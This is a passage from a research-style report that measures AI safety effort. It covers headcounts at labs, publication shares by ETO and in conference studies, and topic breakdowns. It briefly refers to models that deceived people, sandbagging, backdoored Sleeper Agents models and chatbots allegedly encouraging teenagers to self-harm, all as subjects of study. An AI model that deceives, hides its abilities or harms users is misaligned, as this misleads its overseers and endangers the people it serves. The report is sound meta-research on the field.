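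In a later 80,000 Hours article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) gave a much larger estimate, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI. She considered 1,100 an undercount because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. For comparison, she noted that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

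The larger figure is a judgement that isn't based on a list of organisations. But 80,000 Hours recommends these careers partly because so few people pursue them. A higher number weakens that argument, so the charity is less likely to have exaggerated it.

### Safety staff at four companies

The biggest gap in these counts is staff at the companies that build the most capable models. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to say (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026). She then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work.

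Her column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies have more than 11,000 employees, so these people make up at most 3.4% of the staff. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who try to align AI with human values, keep the systems secure, or stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also counted staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people probably don't work full time on safety. On the other hand, a search of public profiles will miss anyone who doesn't describe their work online.

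OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic told Olson that the work of all its key teams included safety, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many people there spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer can do useful safety work without belonging to a safety team. But outsiders can't check the company's claim unless it publishes a number and defines what that number counts. It could do this, because it knows what its employees do.

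McAleese listed 105 technical and non-technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. Replacing these with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his worldwide total from about 1,100 to about 1,370, so even a large undercount at the labs would not bring the total to several thousand. Qureshi's figure could be right only if most of the missing people work in universities, in governments or at companies that neither count covered.

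### Closed teams and changed jobs

Counts of lab staff also go out of date quickly. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team had about 20 members. Olson recounts in Mint that within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to put ads in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to influence users in ways nobody understands. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values govern actions.

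In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised again, putting safety and research under one vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

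If safety researchers join general research teams, a headcount based on job titles will fall even if they all keep doing the same work. The reorganisation might also reduce the time they spend on safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

In the most recent departures, OpenAI confirmed in early October 2026 that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

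OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge. Losing three people hardly changes the worldwide total, but few others knew as much about the year's most serious incident.

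Companies can also add people quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 people Glass.ai had identified as its entire safety staff five months earlier. Whether this more than doubled Anthropic's safety effort depends on which of the work counts as safety. Stopping criminals from stealing a model helps prevent malicious use, but preventing outages mostly helps paying customers.

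### More graduates than jobs

Newcomers often enter the field through fellowships, in which they do research under an experienced mentor for a few weeks or months. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) reports that MATS, one of the best known of many such programmes, has supported several hundred people since 2021. According to an estimate from April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships that year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

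The two figures are hard to reconcile. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of this year's graduates did so, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year. But growth of 21% would add only about 127 technical FTEs, or one for every 16 to 20 graduates.

Several things could explain the gap. MATS is unusually selective and well known, so graduates of shorter or remote programmes may be less likely to stay in the field. Some people may complete more than one fellowship and appear in the total twice. Others may take jobs at universities or in general research teams, which McAleese's method misses. Many graduates may also look for safety work and not find it.

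Hiring managers' accounts partly support the last explanation. They report plenty of junior applicants but a shortage of experienced researchers who can work without supervision and mentor others. A small organisation with only one person able to supervise beginners can't take on ten of them. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty. Organisations also struggle to find senior managers, and only a few dozen people worldwide decide which safety projects receive grants.

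One proposed solution to the shortage is to recruit from outside the field. *How much technical talent is there?* examines whether IT consulting firms, some with hundreds of thousands of employees, could supply people for technical safety work. The researchers searched consultants' LinkedIn profiles for machine learning research experience and gave some firms a trial task lasting several days. If safety organisations began to hire such firms, anyone counting the people in the field would have to decide how to classify a consultant who might spend three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour and the next three improving a bank's customer service.

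## What share of AI research papers is about them?

Most headcounts miss professors who study AI safety but have never worked for an AI safety organisation. A count of papers from a database can include their work. The same databases also hold the rest of AI research, so researchers can use them to calculate safety's share directly.

Early counts relied on keywords. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for eleven topics, including fairness, explainability and reward hacking, and adjusted the searches until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a large increase in research on these topics since 2015 but did not compare it with AI research as a whole. Keywords are also imprecise, because a search for "alignment" finds papers about lining up two medical scans as well as papers about human values. More recent counts use a classifier, a program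 that labels each paper based on its title and abstract.

### The whole literature

ETO used its classifier to produce the widely reported estimate that 2% of AI research is about safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *The state of global AI research* put the total for AI at about 1.2 million. Those rounded numbers give 2.5%, so the exact share was probably a little above 2%. Safety articles grew by 315% over the period and AI articles by 121%, so safety's share in 2022 was about 1.9 times its share in 2017 (4.15 ÷ 2.21).

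ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the period forward a year, to 2018–2023. It counted about 45,000 safety articles, again about 2% of AI research.

The current figures cover 2019 to 2024 and point to a higher share. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and says they make up 21% of the world's total. The total is therefore:

11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,300

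Because ETO rounds the 21%, the true total could be between about 55,000 and 57,700. China's 6,772 articles, which are 12% of the total, give almost the same estimate. Across all AI research, ETO lists 459,932 Chinese articles, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.84 million articles worldwide. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of AI research.

Dividing one set of national figures by the other gives a share for each country. The growth columns compare 2024 with 2019.

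| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety's share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
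| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Chinese organisations publish far more AI research than American ones but much less on safety. China also has more of the most cited AI articles (33%, against 24% for the United States) but fewer of the most cited safety articles (16%, against 30%). The gap is closing, since safety's share of Chinese AI articles roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while its share of American ones rose by about a quarter. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it may be missing Chinese safety research.

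Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The Academy published nearly 26,000 AI articles in the same years, so under 2% of them were about safety. The share is higher at some companies, including Microsoft at 7% (326 of 4,641) and IBM at 9% (241 of 2,673). The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. ETO collects journal articles, preprints and similar papers, and those two companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites.

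ETO's successive editions are hard to compare. The share of safety articles with American authors was 40% in the first, 30% in the second and is 21% now. China and India account for part of that drop, but ETO has also changed its data. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some counts, and dropped a commercial database, which removed about 7% of publications. ETO found that the removal had little effect on overall totals. Still, the rise from a little over 2% to about 3% may be partly due to changes in the data.

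The classifier makes mistakes too. ETO's *Documentation* reports that 73.1% of the articles it labelled as safety research in a test were correct, and that it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test. Taken at face value, these errors nearly cancel out:

56,300 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 51,600

But the articles that staff labelled by hand came partly from conferences and workshops related to safety, so safety research was probably more common among them than in AI research generally. False positives distort a count more when the topic is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the roughly 1.8 million other AI articles, it would add 18,000 articles, about a third of the total. People also disagree about the right label. When ETO had colleagues relabel 256 articles, the two labels matched in 75% of cases.

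Semafor, which first reported the 2% figure, noted that ETO's parent organisation had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that also funds AI safety research. A low figure helps the case for more funding. However, ETO chose a broad definition that includes bias and explainability, which makes the share larger.

The share is low partly because ETO counts AI research broadly. Its 1.84 million articles cover any use of AI in any discipline. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, published 1,834 of them, more than Meta. Few of State Grid's articles are likely to have advanced the general-purpose systems that worry safety researchers. The conferences where AI researchers publish their main results are useful for comparing safety research with work on such systems.

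### Three leading conferences

Much of the best-known research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, appears at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They accept between 20% and 30% of submitted papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classifies all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards and finds that 2,328 (4.2%) are about safety.

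The team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on the most advanced models and on misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

A paper showing that a hiring program favours men would go under ethics and fairness, and one measuring how often an image classifier mislabels blurred photographs would go under reliability. ETO could count both as safety research. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

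| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers was close to its 4.2% average in few of these years. It stayed at 1.5% or below until 2023, and 91% of all the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The 25-fold rise since 2019 looks large partly because it starts from nine papers. The share nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024, and that increase is more informative because there were already enough papers for chance to matter little.

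NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place, so the year's total of safety papers will rise above 999. Safety's 8.3% share may change less, because it has been similar at all three conferences.

The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions. But its write-up gives no overall error rate, and the team admits that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

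A larger gap is that the count includes only papers the main conferences accepted. It leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company and government reports, and blog posts, which the team says make up a large part of safety research. It would miss, for example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the AI Security Institute's report on its own agents. Some capability research also appears only in such places, so it isn't clear whether including these sources would raise or lower safety's share. The team describes its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not a survey of the whole safety field.

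### Researchers outside the safety organisations

To see who produced or supported the safety papers, the team searched their full text for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to check whether each name appeared as an author's employer, in an acknowledgement or only in passing.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, not counting 45 safety papers the team couldn't retrieve. The known safety organisations are publishing more each year, but most of the growth comes from researchers with no visible tie to them.

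This supports the critics who thought McAleese's headcount of about 1,100 was too low. He started from a list of organisations, which would miss many of the people who wrote the other 804 papers from 2026. The number of papers doesn't show how many full-time equivalents to add, however, because one paper may have ten authors who each spent a few weeks on it before going back to another subject.

The team calls its 16% figure a lower bound and estimates that it missed about 10% of the ties to organisations. Including those would raise the count from 150 to roughly 167, still less than a fifth of the total.

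The ranking of organisations depends on how the team gives credit. If a paper counts only for the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If it counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Staff at these companies often advise or write with outside researchers who lead the work. The team was also stricter with companies than with other organisations, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-written or mentored. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and no other charitable funder appears in more than 10.

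### Safety and ethics at ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers more conferences but a shorter period, from 2020 to 2025. Its 69,290 papers come from the same three conferences, AAAI (another general AI conference), three conferences on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% (34 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025.

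These results are very close to those from the three conferences. For 2024 the shares are 4.0% and 4.2%, and for 2025 they are 6.4% and 6.1%. Over the six years both studies cover, safety makes up 3.1% of papers at the ten conferences and 3.2% at the three. The higher overall figure of 4.2% comes from including 2026.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts aren't independent. In *Whose Safety?*, 59% of the papers come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Both studies used DeepSeek models and four classes with almost the same names. If these models misclassify safety research, both counts could be affected.

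Silva and Oduro tested their labels. They sorted papers in two stages, first keeping any that might be about safety or ethics, then dropping those in which it was only a side note. The first stage kept 3,172 safety papers and the second confirmed 2,182. Without the second stage, safety's share would be 4.6% instead of 3.1%.

They then had a model from another company label samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage and 85% of the time on which to confirm at the second. The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because most papers pass the second stage and two models would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

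κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46 for the second stage, which implies that the models would agree about 72% of the time by chance. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this stage and agreed with the original model on 29.

The study also counts ethics papers. Their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%, while their number grew from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences expanded. Safety papers overtook them in 2025. About 97% of the safety papers are at the machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 are at the three ethics conferences, which publish about a third of the ethics papers.

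Silva and Oduro asked whose injuries AI safety research treats as a safety problem. They argue that AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that already affect the public, particularly anti-Black racism. About 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities.

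Their rules explain part of this contrast. A mention of catastrophic risk does not by itself count as harm to people, even though the catastrophe might kill millions. Papers on social bias in language models usually go into the ethics class, so few papers on race could count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this second point and offer a test that doesn't depend on the classes. They looked at how 254 papers focused on race described the harm they studied, and only three described it in terms of safety. That is better evidence for their argument, though it shows how researchers label such work, not whether they do enough of it.

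### Why the percentages differ

ETO uses the broadest definition of safety but gets the lowest recent share, about 3% for 2019–2024, because it compares safety papers with all published AI research. The other two counts compare them only with papers at selective conferences.

Widening the definition while keeping the same conferences raises the share. In 2025, safety and ethics together made up 12.4% of the papers covered by *Whose Safety?*, about twice the share for safety alone. Adding research on reliability and explainability, which ETO also counts, would raise the share further. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition of AI safety that includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, the share at these conferences should be at least 12.4%.

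Silva and Oduro measured the effect of the definition more directly by comparing their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, the study of safety and ethics research. Of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety, they classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The papers moved to reliability reflect a difference in definition, because *Mind the Gap!* treats robustness and the measurement of uncertainty as safety topics. According to Silva and Oduro, the papers moved to general machine learning use safety terms in another sense. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where Silva and Oduro kept 81% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had placed in that class.

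Definitions can also distort a trend. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier is usually reliability research, but a paper on fooling a language model is safety research. A team that moved from the first subject to the second in 2023 would add to the measured growth of safety research even if its concerns stayed the same. Nobody has measured how many of the new safety papers resulted from such moves.

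Subjects can also leave the field. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces how this technique began as a safety topic and became a standard way to build chatbots, and counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The total for recent years could change substantially depending on whether a classifier still counts the technique as safety research or as ordinary product development.

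### What the leading labs publish

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate what share of the research at frontier labs is about safety, which none of these counts shows. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list of publications. He used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title alone whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve to each company's results to see how safety's share had changed.

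The share was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at Google DeepMind. It was falling steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety among the three. Finke concluded that this reputation came mostly from work done around 2023. He also offered a more innocent explanation for the decline, that Anthropic might have kept up its safety research while publishing more about its products.

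He was cautious about comparing the companies because his estimates' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and because a paper on a publications list isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page. OpenAI also seemed to have a higher bar for publishing a post than Anthropic did.

Readers found further problems when Finke posted the study on a forum. One pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. He accepted the criticism and said he would need to produce a new version. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models and can publish it freely, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its output.

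The same reader's more basic objection was that labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better language model, so public papers can't show how labs divide their work between safety and capabilities. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that most never are.

An invented lab shows how misleading the published share can be. Suppose it completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects every year.

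| | Safety projects published | Capability projects published | Safety's share of publications | Safety's share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 8 | 50% | 10% |
| Second year | 8 | 24 | 25% | 10% |

Safety was a tenth of the lab's research in both years, but on its website it appeared to be half in the first year and then to fall by half, because the lab had become more open about its products. Secrecy could also make safety's share look too small. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told Finke that they found it harder to get permission to publish, and his count would miss research that stays inside the company.

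The objection also applies, less strongly, to the other counts. Reporting on ETO's figures, Semafor observed that large technology companies had published fewer papers since the success of ChatGPT and were keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. If they hold back capability research more often than safety research, safety's share of published papers will rise even if nobody does more safety research. University researchers have less reason to keep results secret, so this probably explains only part of the increase at the conferences.

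The table sets out what each count measured.

| Count | What counts as safety | Papers covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | Broad: includes bias, robustness and explainability | About 1.2 million AI articles with an English title or abstract | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO, second edition | Same | AI articles with an English title and abstract | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
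| ETO, current figures | Same | About 1.84 million English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 3%, calculated from national figures |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Narrow: advanced models and misalignment | 55,794 papers at three conferences | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 4.2% overall, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow: misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025; ethics 5–7% each year |
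| Finke | A language model's judgement of each title | 378 posts and papers from three labs | OpenAI 2016–2025, Anthropic 2021–2025, Google DeepMind from 2023 | Rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic |

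## Which harms get the most research and which the least?

A paper can count as AI safety research without studying any particular harm. For example, a researcher might trace how a language model adds two numbers, hoping that the same technique will one day expose a model that deceives its users, but the paper is about arithmetic. A count of safety papers that includes such work can therefore be very different from a count of papers on deceptive AI, which would leave it out.

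The team that classified the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 also assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subjects. The table gives the usual meaning of each label.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model's internal activity produces its answers | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 457 | 19.6% |
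| Adversarial robustness | Keep a model reliable when someone tampers with its input | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its flaws before others do | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers around a model | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model can do harmful things, such as help to make a weapon | 55 | 2.4% |
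| Monitoring | Watch a model in use for signs of misbehaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what goes wrong when several AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or covertly pursue goals of their own | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it tried | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Give a model a flaw on purpose in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |
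| Biological risk | Study how AI could help someone cause disease | 3 | 0.1% |
| Four other subjects | Study the theory of agents, policy, forecasting, or the welfare of AI systems | 63 | 2.7% |

Most of these labels describe a method that could apply to many harms. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming make up 60% of the papers. The same three subjects lead in Silva and Oduro's ten-conference count, where they make up 72%. Adding adversarial robustness would raise the 60% to 73%, so the two counts may differ mainly in how they classify attacks on models.

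Few papers have a particular danger as their main subject. For scheming and deception, the shares are:

34 ÷ 2,328 ≈ 1.5% of safety papers

34 ÷ 55,794 ≈ 0.06% of all accepted papers

That is about one accepted paper in 1,640. For biological risk it is one in 18,600.

### An earlier favourite

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There was almost no work on dangerous capabilities, scheming or monitoring until later.

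In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) described the field before that change. They used a map from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, that grouped the world's research papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. They searched for clusters where safety terms were fairly common, then read samples to check that the papers were relevant. They kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers, with 6,154 in clusters on robustness, 5,004 in clusters on interpretability and 4,039 in clusters on reward learning. In reward learning, a system uses people's behaviour or feedback to work out what they want.

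A single cluster of 4,406 papers, 29% of all the papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a system fail. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and a program labelled it an ostrich. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

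They also doubted how much of the reward-learning work was about safety, because much of it seemed to come from researchers who wanted robots to respond better to individual users. Even with these papers included, the eight clusters made up less than 1% of AI research.

The method favours large, established topics because Toner and Acharya dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sampled papers were relevant. They would have missed research on a rare harm if it was scattered among papers on other subjects. They also defined AI safety as technical work on unintended behaviour, which covers criminals fooling an AI system but not using a working one for fraud.

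### Why scheming and biological risk look so small

A low count doesn't prove that a harm is neglected, because general methods can help with specific harms. For example, Anthropic researchers used interpretability to detect hidden misbehavior in the *Sleeper Agents* models from their internal activity. Each paper in the three-conference count has only one subject, so a paper like theirs could count toward interpretability but not deception.

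But researchers still have to check that a general method works on each particular harm. Hubinger and colleagues could show that safety training had failed to remove a backdoor only because they had built model organisms, which are models with a known flaw. At the three conferences, papers on alignment training outnumber papers on model organisms by 91 to 1. Researchers may therefore be testing general methods too little against the dangers that are supposed to justify them.

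The counts also depend on the choice of labels. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) treats model organisms and the detection of dangerous capabilities as kinds of red-teaming. If the conference team had done the same, red-teaming would have 346 papers instead of 286, and two of the smaller subjects would not appear in the table.

Some research also appears outside conferences. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, collects a year's work wherever it was published. It lists 13 papers on testing for deception, 7 on testing for scheming and 9 on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. That makes 29 papers in one year, nearly as many as the 34 on scheming and deception that the three conferences accepted in eight years.

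The review includes 57 papers on red-teaming, about twice as many as on those three kinds of test. At the conferences, papers on red-teaming outnumber those on scheming and deception by more than eight to one, so the conference figures seem to understate how much attention safety researchers give to deceptive models.

The review lists only six papers on whether models have dangerous knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, and only three on whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers. Arb Research acknowledges that the review mostly covers problems on which people can already write a paper, so it may miss early or unusual work.

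Researchers may also withhold results that could help an attacker. This is plausible for biology, where Hong and colleagues needed an advisory board's permission to publish their trial with beginners. A laboratory trial like theirs might also appear in a biology journal, which neither count would cover. Outsiders can't count unpublished work, so it isn't clear how much of the gap secrecy explains. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for any gap in research on scheming, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have published detailed accounts of models that deceived people.

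### Harm from products in use

Many harms appear only when people use a finished product, for example when they ask a chatbot about a rash or a loan. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how much published research deals with AI products in use. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

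The team used keywords and then a language model to find research on safety and reliability, defined broadly to include bias, privacy and policy. They found 1,178 papers, 12.5% of the total. The share was 16% at the companies and 12% at the universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of which takes place before release.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas they considered high-risk. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of four authors at OpenAI counted as half for OpenAI.

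| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

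Together these areas account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, even though families had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Many papers in the table are probably not about harm. A paper counts as medical if its title or abstract contains a word such as "hospital" or "clinician", and only 26% of the medical papers were also classed as safety research. Some of the rest may just describe a useful tool for doctors. The search also misses relevant work, such as a paper on wrong diagnoses that mentions patients but no hospital or clinician. The first error raises the counts and the second lowers them, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

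Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the gap. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, but publishing research on the harm could reduce sales or help people who are suing them. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies are keeping more of their findings internal, and cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be doing so for competitive reasons, which is a different motive from withholding results because they are dangerous.

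Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the universities weren't selling chatbots and still devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas. Lack of access to the companies' records may have limited their research. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved outside researchers this access while protecting users' privacy and giving the companies some legal protection.

Their data end in March 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. Anthropic has published many more cases of misuse, and Hackenburg and colleagues have run large experiments on persuasion.

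*Brainrot* (2026), a more recent count, sorts papers on generative AI from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences by type of harm. The two leading topics are information hazards (usually leaks of private or dangerous information) and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious actors come third, with far fewer papers. The earlier count of the three machine learning conferences doesn't list discrimination among its safety subjects because it has a separate class for ethics and fairness.

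*Brainrot* counts the fewest articles on threats to people's thinking and mental health, such as addiction or the loss of skills, with 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 (0.06%). Scheming and deception had the same share at the three machine learning conferences, although the two studies cover different papers and years. The little-studied harms therefore include some from products that people already use every day, as well as the speculative dangers of future systems.

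### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Research on discrimination belongs mostly to AI ethics, which has its own conferences and traditions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

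To decide where each paper belonged, Roytburg and Miller compared its keywords:

Score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 is a safety paper, one with a score of 0 is an ethics paper, and anything in between is mixed. For example, an abstract that contains "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "hate speech" has two safety keywords and one ethics keyword, so it scores 0.67 and counts as mixed. Authors were scored in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

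| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the two sides lowers each group's percentage but counts only once in the total. For every 100 such links, the group percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

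(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

Part of the division that Roytburg and Miller call a schism comes from their method. An author's score depends on the author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they will often land on the same side even if neither cares which side the other is on. To test whether the result could be chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' labels or the links between them at random. Shuffling removes the effect of shared papers along with any real preference for co-authors on the same side, so the test can't separate the two.

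Mixed authors make up 51% of the people with at least two papers, which also fits poorly with a schism. Some may count as mixed only because of the keywords, since "explainability" counts towards safety and "transparency" towards ethics, though both can refer to making a system's decisions understandable.

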